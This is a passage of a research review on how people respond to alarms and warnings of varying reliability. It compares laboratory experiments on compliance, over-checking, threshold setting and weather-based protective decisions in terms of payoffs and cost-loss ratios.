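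Manzey and colleagues describe the 16 who ignored nearly all alarms as showing an extreme "cry-wolf effect", the usual name for disregarding an alarm that has often been false. Under these payoffs, however, ignoring the alarms was the best policy, and people who kept responding did worse. At a PPV of 0.3, ignoring every alarm earned an average of 0.8 points per alarm. The five people with a mixed strategy heeded 47% of alarms, which would earn about 0.05 points per alarm, while strict matching would have earned 0.32. The participant who obeyed nearly every alarm at a PPV of 0.1 gave up about 130 points per block compared with ignoring them, more than people in the low-PPV groups typically earned from the whole ordering task.

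Eleven of the 23 people at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3 responded too often. At 0.7 and 0.9, where the best policy was to heed every alarm, 5 of 21 responded too little, though they still heeded 84% of alarms on average. The seven who used mixed strategies at 0.5 are harder to fault, because their choices didn't affect their points from the alarms.

Ignorance of the odds cannot explain the over-response. Participants first worked through 100 practice containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and estimated how often the detector was right. The experimenters then showed them the true figures. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) analyse the estimates from what appear to be the same 56 people. Those with the least reliable alarms overestimated the PPV, and those with the most reliable ones underestimated it. But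 rework would have made sense on points only if a person still believed that most alarms were true after being shown that 70% or 90% were false.

Wiczorek and Manzey also asked participants how much they trusted the alarms. Perceived PPV predicted how often participants responded (a correlation of 0.65), and trust did not account for this link. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.5, where alarms were least predictable, and somewhat higher at 0.1, where participants responded least. Participants who ignored alarms seem to have done so because they had worked out that responding wasn't worthwhile, which would explain their behavior even if they didn't feel let down by the system.

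A personal dislike of missing faults would explain some of the over-response. At a PPV of 0.1, heeding alarms makes sense to someone who considers a missed fault at least nine times as bad as needless rework. At a PPV of 0.3, the threshold is 2.3 times. But such a person should heed every alarm, and only one participant in each group did. The mixed strategies look more like a compromise. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants were reluctant to simply ignore alarms and hoped to catch some real faults by chance while getting on with their orders.

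### How other alarm experiments compare

Other experimenters have also found that people keep responding to unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms with PPVs of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Manzey and colleagues report that most of these students roughly matched their response rate to the PPV, with some tendency to respond more often, and that only about 10% responded to all alarms or none. In experiment 1 of the chemical plant study, 35 of 56 people were extreme responders. Part of the difference may come from the definition, since Manzey and colleagues counted anyone who responded to more than 90% or less than 10% of alarms as extreme. Their groups with PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9 also had more to gain from an extreme policy than anyone in the earlier experiment.

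In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Joachim Meyer had students sort items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning light. The students adjusted only partly to the light's validity and kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when they were built into the display they were judging.

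The closest match between payoffs and behaviour comes from *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995). Participants earned bonuses and paid penalties for how accurately they tracked in a background task and how quickly they responded to warnings, so answering a warning at once put tracking at risk. Most responses were fast when the warnings' positive predictive value (PPV) was 0.39 or higher, and most were slow at 0.25, the lowest value. At middling to low PPVs, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer.

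If that judgement is right, the PPV at which a fast response became worthwhile was probably between 0.25 and 0.39. The two clusters would then be expected, because people close to the threshold lose little by choosing either response. Unlike the students in the chemical plant, these participants could delay, so they did not have to choose between full compliance and none when an alarm was doubtful. The preliminary experiment tested how people adapt to different PPVs under a single set of payoffs.

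### Checking an alarm before acting on it

Operators can often look at a gauge or a camera before they shut anything down. Checking also takes time and effort, and a person who checks every alarm may lose more by checking than they gain from the alarms.

In experiment 2, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants open an image of the flagged container that always showed whether it was faulty. This took about eight seconds, during which they could not fill orders. Someone who ignores alarms at a PPV of 0.1 is wrong 10% of the time, as is someone who heeds them at a PPV of 0.9. Each error turns a gain of 2 points into a loss of 2, so a check saves an average of 0.4 points in either case. The saving rises to 1.2 points at PPVs of 0.3 and 0.7 and to 2 points at 0.5, so Manzey and colleagues expected participants to check most at 0.5 and least at 0.1 and 0.9.

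Participants checked less at a PPV of 0.9, where the most common response was to obey the alarm directly. At 0.1, they checked almost every alarm, although nine in ten checks confirmed that nothing was wrong. Nobody in that group ignored nearly all alarms, whereas 7 of 12 had done so when checking was impossible. Because they checked so often, participants at 0.1 made the most accurate decisions, getting 98% right. Those at 0.9 got only 87% right, slightly worse than if they had obeyed every alarm.

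Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour at low PPVs "over-checking". Whether it wasted points depends on how many points participants lost by checking instead of filling orders. At the pace of experiment 1, eight seconds of ordering was worth a little over 1 point, far more than the 0.4 points that a check saved at a PPV of 0.1. But participants in the low-PPV groups filled only about 14 fewer orders per block than their counterparts in experiment 1. That is 21 points spread over some 40 to 50 alarms, or around half a point each, so checking nearly broke even. The difference in checking between PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9 is better evidence of a bias, because a check was worth the same at both, however many points were lost by making it. At 0.9, participants accepted a 10% risk of reworking a sound container, but at 0.1 they gave up ordering time to avoid a 10% risk of passing a faulty one.

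Participants also became suspicious of green lights, going from checking almost none to checking about 40% of them when the share that were correct fell from 98% to 93%.

#### A longer check

Checking took more work in Experiment 3. The 60 participants had to inspect both temperature and pressure to be sure about a container, which took about 14 seconds. If people weighed the effort of checking against its value, they should have reduced checking most where it was least valuable.

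When checking took longer, participants checked somewhat less overall, but the pattern across PPVs stayed the same. Checking remained the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, and only 3 of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms. Manzey and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour is stable. It is weaker evidence that people disregard the cost of checking, because the longer check was more tedious but may hardly have reduced their earnings. Participants filled about 59 orders in the block, the same number as in the first block of experiment 2.

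In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey compared ordinary alarms with graded ones, which indicate how likely a danger is. When they increased the cost of checking, participants with graded alarms did no better than those with ordinary ones, even though graded alarms ought to be most useful when checks are costly, since people can save their checks for the doubtful cases.

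#### A heavier workload

In experiment 4, another 60 participants had a third task, replacing coolant in the plant's tanks by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each completed exchange took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. Manzey and colleagues describe this as an increase in workload, but it also made time more valuable. Participants earned about 163 points per block from their other tasks, compared with 88 in the first block of experiment 2, so every second spent on a check meant giving up nearly twice as many points.

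This time participants behaved differently. At a PPV of 0.1 they ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7 and 0.9 they obeyed most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5, where it was more useful. When green lights were 93% reliable, they checked only about 9% of them. All of these changes are in the direction that a higher response cost for checking would justify, and Manzey and colleagues describe the decisions at extreme PPVs as more rational than before.

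The bias against misses shrank but did not disappear. Participants still checked far more alarms at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7, although a check was worth 1.2 points in both cases. A third task also splits attention and may leave people too busy to check, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of response cost from that of overload. The distinction may not matter much to control room designers, because operators who are short of time will stop checking, and will also stop responding if their alarms are mostly false.

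That is a good outcome only when a missed danger is no worse than a false alarm, which is seldom true in a power station or a cockpit. Manzey and colleagues recommend that operators be required to respond to every alarm where misses are much more serious and nobody can check whether the alarm is true. Pilots already follow such a rule for airliner collision warnings. The experiments also made responding unrealistically easy. Participants "reworked" a container with a couple of mouse clicks, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated compliance at high PPVs.

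### How rarely experimenters vary the penalty

All four chemical plant experiments kept the penalties for a missed fault and for needless rework at 2 points each. Participants adapted to changes in the PPV and, in experiment 4, to a change in the value of their time, but the experiments did not test whether they would adapt to a change in the penalties. Research on alarms has often varied reliability, workload, the look of the display and the kinds of error a detector makes, but very few experiments have held the alarm fixed and varied the penalty for ignoring it or for responding needlessly.

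Some experimenters set unequal penalties. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, Maltz and Meyer (2001) penalised participants heavily for wrongly letting production continue. Under such a penalty, heeding warnings that are mostly false can be the best policy, although the same behaviour counted as over-response in the chemical plant. To learn whether people notice the penalty, an experimenter needs a second group with a different one.

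Other experiments impose no monetary penalty. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, paid student pilots $9 an hour to keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. They told the pilots to give slightly more weight to the tracking task. When the alert produced more false alarms, pilots complied with it less and tracked better. This shows a trade-off between responding to the alert and tracking, but because pay was flat, there is no way to calculate whether the pilots favored one task too much.

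A small change to the simulated chemical plant would supply the missing comparison. At a PPV of 0.7, the best policy is to heed every alarm. If the penalty for needless rework were 8 points instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 0.71 and it would be best to ignore every alarm. The same change in the penalty for a missed fault would make it best to heed every alarm at a PPV of 0.3. An experimenter could then count how many people switched. The dot task suggests that too few would, since its participants adapted much less to rewards than to probabilities. Nearly all the good adaptation in alarm experiments is to probabilities, which does not show that people adapt as well to costs.

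### Changing the story and leaving the points alone

Outside the laboratory, people usually learn the stakes from a description, such as a warning that a tumour may be present. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) varied the description while keeping the payoffs the same. Their 72 students looked at a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and decided whether it contained a 3. An automatic aid also indicated whether a 3 was present. Half the participants believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

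All participants gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. They could spend 2 points to see the picture again for three seconds. A second look was therefore worthwhile if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points, whether the picture showed cancer or tissue.

Participants who thought they were screening for cancer bought more second looks than those who thought they were sorting tissue. The story mattered most with an aid that was prone to false alarms, whose "target" verdicts were right 60% of the time and whose "no target" verdicts were right 80% of the time. People using this aid took the most second looks of any group when they believed the cancer story and the fewest when they believed the tissue story. The story had little effect with an aid that was prone to misses or one that made both errors equally often. It also affected how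 often people doubted a "no target" verdict more than how often they doubted a "target" one.

Because the points were identical, the number of second looks that would earn the most points was the same under both stories for a given aid and level of skill. At least one of the groups using the false-alarm-prone aid must therefore have taken more or fewer second looks than that. Participants evidently cared about something besides their points, and a brief mention of cancer was enough to make that concern affect their behavior.

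The evidence is fairly thin, however. Each combination of story and aid had about 12 people, and the difference between aids only just reached statistical significance. Wiczorek and Meyer also changed the bars as well as the story. The cancer group saw red and green bars marked "target" and "no target", while the tissue group saw two shades of blue marked "tissue A" and "tissue B". A red bar may make people more careful whatever it stands for.

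An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, Günzler and Manzey (2013) replaced the alarm with a neutrally named "assistant system" and gave participants a low-risk monitoring job. One group received cues that were 90% correct, and the other received cues that were 10% correct. The group with the poor cues put a great deal of effort into checking them, and the other group did not, almost exactly as in the chemical plant. Günzler and Manzey conclude that people are generally more willing to make a mistake by following an automated aid than by contradicting it, however risky the setting.

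Their result makes it unlikely that the chemical plant story alone caused the over-checking. But reluctance to contradict an aid cannot explain what Wiczorek and Meyer saw. Both verdicts are advice, yet participants bought more second looks after "no target" than after "target", even when the aid was equally reliable about both. A fear of missing a target fits this better. It would also explain why the tissue group showed the same preference, since they were also looking for a 3 and could overlook it, regardless of the labels on the screen.

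## Paying for protection and for better alarms

Economists have studied a simpler version of the control-room problem, in which subjects know the odds of a loss, can buy protection against it, and have no other task to do. Subjects can also state the most they would pay for an alarm of a given quality, which indicates how well they understand what false alarms and misses cost them.

Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, ran such an experiment with 207 people, mostly students, at the University of Arkansas. Each subject started with $25, plus a $5 fee for turning up. In each round, a computer drew a ball from a box of black and white balls. A black ball cost the subject $20, unless the subject had paid $5 for protection. The cost-loss ratio was 0.25, so protection raised average earnings whenever a black ball was more than 25% likely.

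Subjects completed four tasks of six rounds each, and one round drawn at random determined their pay. In the first task, they decided whether to protect, knowing only the share of black balls in the box. In the second, they made the same decision with a hint about the ball's colour. In the third, they estimated how likely a black ball was after each possible hint, and in the fourth, they stated how much they would pay for a hint.

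The hints came from cartoon gremlins. An honest gremlin always named the true colour, a "black-swamp" gremlin always said black, and a "white-swamp" gremlin always said white. Subjects saw which gremlins were in the group but not which one the computer had picked to give the hint. If one gremlin in five is a black-swamp gremlin and the rest are honest, the hint is an alarm that sounds for 20% of white (safe) balls and never misses a black one. Replacing the black-swamp gremlin with a white-swamp one gives an alarm that misses 20% of black balls but gives no false alarms.

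Subjects could therefore see an alarm's error rates without having to interpret a conditional probability. Some hints were also certain to be right. In a group of honest and black-swamp gremlins, only the honest ones can say "white", so this all-clear is always true.

### Protection with and without a hint

Without a hint, 13% of subjects bought protection when the risk was 10%, and 70% did when it was 30%. Most people therefore started buying protection at roughly the threshold given by the cost-loss rule. About 29% started at risks between 5% and 15%, which suggests that they were risk-averse.

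The table shows what subjects did with a hint. The last column gives the share of cases in which protecting would have raised average earnings.

| Hint | Errors the group could make | Average chance of a black ball | Protected | Should have protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "White" | None | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| "White" | Misses | 12% | 24% | 6% |
| "White" | False alarms | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| "White" | Both | 11% | 41% | 8% |
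| "Black" | None | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| "Black" | Misses | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| "Black" | False alarms | 51% | 81% | 88% |
| "Black" | Both | 54% | 88% | 92% |

When an all-clear was certainly right but came from a group known to give false alarms, 28% of subjects still paid $5 for protection, although no loss was possible. When a warning was certainly right, only 83% to 86% protected, and the rest accepted a sure loss of $20 to save $5. Risk aversion cannot explain either error, because no risk remained. It also cannot explain why 41% protected after an all-clear that left an 11% chance of a black ball, when only 13% of the same subjects had protected at a known risk of 10%.

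Subjects clearly protected less often than they should have after warnings that were certain to be true, which ought to be the easiest to heed. When a warning might have been false, they protected nearly as often as they should have, and the small shortfall was within the margin of error.

Mistaken beliefs explain part of this pattern. After a certain all-clear from a group that gave false alarms, subjects put the chance of a black ball at 21% on average, although it was zero. After a certain warning from a group that could miss, they put it at 62%, although it was 100%. But 62% is far above the 25% at which protection starts to pay, so doubts of that size should rarely have stopped anyone from protecting. When Ugarov and colleagues controlled for each subject's stated beliefs, protection after an all-clear still rose with the group's false alarm rate.

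The subjects' own accounts suggest another reason for the shortfall. Several wrote that they protected if any of the gremlins were not honest, and otherwise did not. Taken literally, this rule leaves a person unprotected when all the gremlins are honest and one warns of a black ball. They may have been thinking only of all-clears, but any who applied the rule to both hints would have ignored warnings that were certain to be correct, for reasons unrelated to the price of protection.

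Subjects also had to choose a response to each hint before hearing it. Ugarov and colleagues point to evidence that people's beliefs are less accurate when they reason about a signal in advance, so the same people might do better if they responded after receiving a warning.

### What a hint is worth

In the last task, subjects chose the highest price they would pay for a hint, from $0 to $5 in steps of 50 cents. The computer then drew a price at random. Subjects whose maximum was at least that price paid it and got the hint, and the others played without one. Since a subject's answer could not change the price, subjects did best by answering truthfully.

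A hint is worth the amount by which it lowers a person's average costs. Let b be the share of black balls, f the false alarm rate (the share of white balls that lead to a "black" hint) and m the miss rate (the share of black balls that lead to a "white" hint). For someone who follows the hint and cares only about average earnings,

value = min(C, bL) − C × [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f] − bmL,

or zero if the result is negative. The first term is the cost of the cheaper policy without a hint, either always protecting or never protecting. The second is the cost of protecting after every warning, and the third is the average loss from misses.

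Suppose 10% of the balls are black. Without a hint, the best policy is never to protect, which costs an average of $2. If every gremlin is honest, a subject pays $5 for protection on 10% of draws, or $0.50 on average, so the hint is worth $1.50. If one gremlin in five always says "black", warnings come on 28% of draws and protection costs an average of $1.40, so the hint is worth $0.60. The next table gives the values for all four shares of black balls.

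| Black balls | All gremlins honest | One in five always says "black" | One in five always says "white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 20% | $3.00 | $2.20 | $2.40 |
| 30% | $3.50 | $2.80 | $2.60 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

False alarms reduce the value more when black balls are rare, because there are more safe draws on which to raise one, and misses reduce it more when black balls are common. In the formula, the value falls by (1 − b)C for each unit of f and by b(L − C) for each unit of m. These amounts are equal when b is the cost-loss ratio, C/L, which is 25% here. Someone buying an alarm for a rarer danger should therefore worry more about its false alarm rate than its miss rate, even if a miss costs much more than a false alarm.

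Subjects' offers for the hints were close to the hints' value on average, but only 22% of offers fell within 50 cents of that value. A quarter were at least $1 too high, and another quarter were at least 83 cents too low. Average offers rose steadily from $0.86 when 10% of the balls were black to $2.10 when half were, although the hints were worth most at 30%.

Offers fell too little as the expected costs of errors rose. When 10% or 20% of the balls were black, each extra dollar in the expected cost of false alarms widened the gap between the offer and the hint's value by 58 cents, because subjects lowered their offers by only about 42 cents. The expected cost of misses did not widen the gap at those proportions, but when 30% or 50% of the balls were black, each extra dollar of it widened the gap by 37 cents. These estimates are for risk-neutral subjects with fairly accurate beliefs.

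In each case, subjects neglected the error that mattered more. The evidence for this is stronger when the danger is rare. With more black balls, the gap for false alarms was estimated at 30 cents, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the 37-cent gap for misses.

Some overpayment is unavoidable in this design. When 10% of the balls are black and one gremlin in three always says "black", the hint is worth nothing, so any mistaken offer must be too high. Ugarov and colleagues repeated their analysis with a method that allows for the $0 and $5 limits on offers and found much the same pattern, so the limits do not appear to account for the result.

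Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, also found that people respond too little to a signal's quality and so undervalue good signals. Their subjects particularly liked signals that might provide certainty, a preference that Ugarov and colleagues did not find. Ambuehl and Li attribute both results mainly to how people update their beliefs. In the gremlin experiment, however, subjects with more accurate beliefs were no better at adjusting their offers to the costs of errors.

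### Treating false alarms and misses alike

Ugarov and colleagues favor the explanation that many subjects did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Someone who only counts dishonest gremlins will lower an offer by the same amount for a black-swamp gremlin as for a white-swamp one. With 10% black balls, one dishonest gremlin among five should lower the offer by 90 cents if it causes false alarms and by 30 cents if it causes misses. A person who takes off 60 cents for either will pay too much for a hint with false alarms and too little for one with misses. With 50% black balls, misses should lower the offer by much more than false alarms, so taking off the same amount for both leads to the opposite mistakes.

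The data fit this account fairly well. For each share of black balls, false alarm rates and miss rates had nearly the same estimated effect on offers. When asked how they decided whether to protect, 70 of 206 subjects mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins. Subjects also reacted to errors that could not have affected the hint they were considering. They thought a black ball was more likely after a "white" hint if the group contained black-swamp gremlins, although none of them could have given that hint.

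The other explanations fit the results less well. Risk aversion makes misses matter more relative to false alarms however common the danger is, so it could explain why subjects neglected false alarms about rare dangers but not why they neglected misses about common ones. Overweighting small probabilities has the same limitation. Curiosity may also have motivated some offers, since in 295 of 1,242 cases subjects offered money for a hint that would not have changed their decision. But they would have learned the outcome right after the hint anyway, and curiosity does not explain why both errors affected offers equally.

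The instructions may have encouraged the confusion by describing both kinds of swamp gremlin as dishonest, since people may distrust a liar without considering which way it lies. By contrast, the owner of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast can easily tell that it is too sensitive. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people neglect the distinction when they know a source's reliability only from a description than when they know an alarm well.

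The experiment by Ugarov and colleagues also doesn't show how people respond to changes in the price of protection. Protection always cost $5 and an unprotected black ball always cost $20, so the threshold for buying protection stayed at 25% throughout. The expected costs of false alarms and misses varied only because the researchers changed the odds of a black ball and the mix of gremlins. The chemical plant experiments don't show how people respond to price changes either.

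### Letting people set the alarm

Some experimenters have varied the penalties and let participants decide how easily the alarm should sound. People make such choices outside the laboratory too. When a gas blowout killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the rig's general safety alarm was off so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m.

Setting an alarm's threshold is the same problem as placing a criterion in the dot and tone tasks, except that a machine collects the evidence and applies the criterion. The machine can also show people in advance what each setting would do. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that used this arrangement in a simulated factory. A sensor measured each product and showed a red signal if the reading was above the threshold and a green one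 if it was below. Participants had no other information about the product when they decided whether to produce or reject it. They could reset the threshold after every ten products.

Correct decisions neither gained nor lost points. In one condition of experiment 1, participants lost 120 points for producing a faulty item (a miss) and 50 for rejecting a sound one (a false alarm). The other condition reversed the penalties. Rejecting a product loses fewer points on average than producing it when its probability of being faulty exceeds the false alarm penalty divided by the sum of the two penalties. This threshold is 29% when misses have the larger penalty and 71% when false alarms do. Either 15% or 85% of the products were faulty, and participants knew both the penalties and the fault rate.

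The 72 participants, all industrial engineering students, were split into three groups. The first saw the predictive values of each possible threshold (the PPV of the red signal and the share of green signals that would be right). The second saw each threshold's diagnostic values, including the share of faulty products it would catch and the share of sound products it would pass. The third saw neither set of values.

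The table shows the average thresholds that the first two of these groups chose, measured as the natural logarithm of β, so higher values mean a stricter alarm. The first four rows are from experiment 1 and the last three are from experiment 2, in which 57 students did the same task with different combinations of penalties and fault rates.

| Faulty products | Penalty for a false alarm | Penalty for a miss | Optimal threshold | Chosen with predictive values | Chosen with diagnostic values |
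|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50 | 120 | 0.9 | 1.72 | 0.38 |
| 15% | 120 | 50 | 2.6 | 1.92 | 1.17 |
| 85% | 50 | 120 | −2.6 | −1.88 | −0.77 |
| 85% | 120 | 50 | −0.9 | −1.73 | −0.04 |
| 30% | 120 | 50 | 1.72 | 1.30 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 9 | 50 | −0.86 | 0.39 | −0.41 |
| 85% | 120 | 50 | −0.86 | −1.61 | −0.34 |

Reversing the penalties in experiment 1 should have moved the threshold by 1.75, but across all three groups it moved by 0.46, about a quarter of that distance. Changing the fault rate should have moved it by 3.47, but it moved by 1.91, a little over half. As in the dot task, people adapted less to payoffs than to probabilities, although here they faced penalties for errors, got feedback after every decision and had as much time as they wanted.

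Experiment 2 compares penalties and probabilities more directly. Starting from the combination in the fifth row, Botzer and colleagues changed either the penalties or the fault rate, and each change lowered the best threshold by 2.58. Participants who saw predictive values lowered their thresholds by 0.91 when the penalties changed and by 2.91 when the fault rate changed. Those who saw diagnostic values lowered theirs by about a third of the 2.58 in both cases. People may therefore respond less to payoffs than to probabilities by an amount that depends on the information they see.

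Many participants said they looked for a setting that was right about 95% of the time in one respect and about 85% in another, and the average settings roughly fit this rule. This helps explain why the display made such a difference. With predictive values, the rule leads to a strict alarm when faults are rare, because too many of a lenient one's alarms would be false. But a fairly low PPV is acceptable when the penalty for a miss is much larger than the penalty for a false alarm. In the first row of the table, the best threshold gives a PPV of about 72%. Participants who saw predictive values chose one with a PPV of 82%, which made the alarm too strict. Those who saw diagnostic values made it too lenient under the same penalties.

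Both groups made the alarm too strict when they lost 50 points for a miss and only 9 for a false alarm. The best setting catches 94% of faulty products, while the average setting of those who saw predictive values catches 86%. Botzer and colleagues note that, for dangers rarer than one in a thousand, people following the same rule with predictive values would choose an alarm so strict that it detected very little, but they did not test this. All of their participants had taken statistics courses, where 95% is a familiar standard, so other people may not use the rule.

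Participants lost more through these mistakes than through those in the dot task. In experiment 1, they lost an average of 8.7 points per product if they saw predictive values, 9.9 if they saw diagnostic values and 11.8 if they saw neither. The hit rates that Botzer and colleagues report imply a d′ of 2.5. With a detector that good, someone using the best thresholds would lose only about 5 points per product, and someone who left the threshold at neutral and always obeyed the signal would lose about 9. Participants therefore gained little or nothing from being able to adjust the alarm, partly because their settings varied widely around the averages.

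Obeying a badly set alarm may not be worthwhile, either. When 15% of products are faulty and false alarms are the costlier error, an alarm left at its neutral setting is right about 60% of the time it sounds, less than the 71% needed to make rejecting the product worthwhile. Participants still followed their signals at least 90% of the time on average.

*An empirical study of adaptive warnings* (Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, 1998) had earlier reported a more encouraging result. According to Botzer and colleagues, participants who adjusted the threshold themselves performed almost as well as those whose system set the best threshold automatically. Yet about 30% of the adjustments went in the wrong direction. Both findings can be true if small moves away from the best threshold barely reduced earnings, as in many detection tasks.

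The best setting for an alarm also depends on the person who hears it. In *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000) paid ten drivers for safe overtaking decisions in a simulator. The drivers did better with a lenient alarm, which caught every dangerous gap but often gave false alarms, than with no alarm. They did better still with a stricter alarm that missed some dangerous gaps but never gave false alarms. Four of the ten drivers sometimes ignored the lenient alarm and overtook, possibly because of its earlier false alarms.

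Users seem to prefer stricter alarms when given the choice. *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) used a simulated computer security task to compare a fixed, lenient alarm with one whose threshold participants could choose. Participants who could choose tended to set high thresholds, which give fewer false alarms. They complied with the alarms more often and performed better than the group with the fixed alarm. Those more willing to take financial risks chose higher thresholds.

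Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that users often cannot find the right threshold, partly because they react strongly to false alarms and partly because they need information that is hard to collect. These problems reinforce each other when the danger is rare. An alarm set to go off easily may give dozens of false alarms in a year, while a stricter one may go many years before it misses a danger.

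The gremlin experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion, since its subjects gave too little weight to false alarms when the danger was rare. But they judged a warning source from a description, before any of its false alarms had disturbed them. Ugarov and colleagues suggest that a smoke alarm that never misses a fire may look like a good purchase at first, but less so after a year of false alarms. By then, the owner may have started to ignore it.

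## Storms and other rare losses over repeated decisions

The owner of a smoke alarm repeatedly decides whether to respond to it and sees each time whether there was a fire. In some experiments with weather forecasts, participants similarly make repeated choices between a small, certain cost and the risk of a much larger loss, and learn after each choice whether the bad weather arrived. This feedback can help them correct early mistakes, but a run of good weather can also mislead them.

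### Salting roads against ice

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, had students play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives a fuller account of what appear to be the same experiments. On each of 120 winter nights, participants saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and could salt the roads for $1,000 of game money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. By the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

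Some participants saw only the forecast temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and advice from a computer, which recommended salting whenever the chance was 17% or more. The table shows the mistakes that 150 students made on nights when the chance of freezing was close to that threshold.

| Information besides the temperature | Salted at a 10–16% chance | Failed to salt at a 17–23% chance |
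|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | 22% | 51% |
| Days out of 100 | 21% | 54% |
| Percentage | 10% | 65% |

Every group failed to salt far more often than it salted needlessly. Neither mistake costs much this close to the threshold, since leaving the roads unsalted at a 20% chance costs an average of $1,200 instead of $1,000. But participants also made more expensive mistakes. In the half of the game with more accurate forecasts, the best policy cost an average of $924 a night. Participants' choices had an expected cost of $1,015 if they saw percentages and $1,064 if they saw only temperatures. Both groups would have done better by salting every night for $1,000.

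In the other half of the game, the forecasts were less accurate and the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so the best policy was to salt every night. Participants who saw percentages had an expected cost of $1,355 a night, compared with $1,521 for those who saw only temperatures.

When LeClerc asked participants about their strategies, those who described a cut-off in percentages put it at 31% on average. That cut-off would be right if the penalty were about $3,300. Of the 155 people who saw percentages or days out of 100, only two mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

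The payment scheme may have encouraged some of this gambling. Participants earned a real dollar for each $1,000 of game money they finished with above $24,000, but lost nothing for finishing below that amount. Salting every night, the safest policy, left them with $24,000 and so earned them nothing, while anyone on course to finish below $24,000 could gamble without risking real money. Many participants had spent their whole budget by the end of the last month, and LeClerc left that month out of these comparisons.

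Results from a later version of the game make it less likely that the scheme explains everything. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested 354 students with a $5,000 penalty and a threshold of 20%. Participants who saw only temperatures could now secure a $3 payment by salting every night. LeClerc excluded anyone who did so, which removed the most cautious players, but exclusions for all reasons totaled only 34 of 388 people. The remaining participants in the temperature-only group still had an expected cost of $1,084 a night, more than the $1,000 cost of always salting.

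#### Whether false alarms or better information made the difference

The computer's advice helped participants little in the original game. They followed it for an average of three nights before first ignoring it. Nearly 60% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, as expected with such a low threshold. In a follow-up, LeClerc explained the cost-loss calculation to one group and told another about the long-run benefit of following the advice, but neither explanation improved participants' decisions.

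The 2015 experiment tested whether people would comply more if the computer gave fewer false alarms. Depending on the group, the computer recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, and the share of false alarms among its recommendations fell from 68% to 53%. Participants did worst with the 10% threshold. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, the kind of change that Roulston and Smith's model supports, did not reliably change compliance or decision quality. Adding the chance of freezing to the advice helped more, lowering the expected cost at the 20% threshold from $1,050 to $991 a night.

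#### One very cold night

In another experiment, LeClerc added a danger that participants had not faced before. On one night, the forecast low was between 2°F and 6°F, with a 10%, 17%, 24% or 31% chance that the temperature would drop to 0°F or below. Ordinary salt would fail at that temperature, and the company would pay a $12,000 penalty unless it had bought special salt for $2,000. One group saw these chances as percentages. Another group saw how much higher the odds were than on a typical winter night, such as 13.5 times higher for the 31% chance.

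| Chance of 0°F or below | Bought special salt: temperature only | With percentage | With comparison to a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

LeClerc divides $2,000 by $12,000 to get a threshold of 17%, and so counts the purchases at 10% as overcautious. But the temperature was almost certain to be below freezing that night, so the company needed at least ordinary salt. Special salt cost $1,000 more, so it was worth buying at any chance above 8.3%. This made it the best choice in all four rows, and participants under-responded more than LeClerc's threshold implies.

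The group that saw percentages did worst. At a 31% chance, ordinary salt had an expected cost of $4,720, including the penalty, yet only 29% of them paid $2,000 for the special salt. Each figure in the table comes from roughly two dozen people, but the differences between the columns are large. Participants may have read 31% as "probably not" but found "13.5 times greater" alarming. Such a comparison would probably sound alarming even for a trivial risk, so it can't replace the percentage.

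### Storm warnings with different damages

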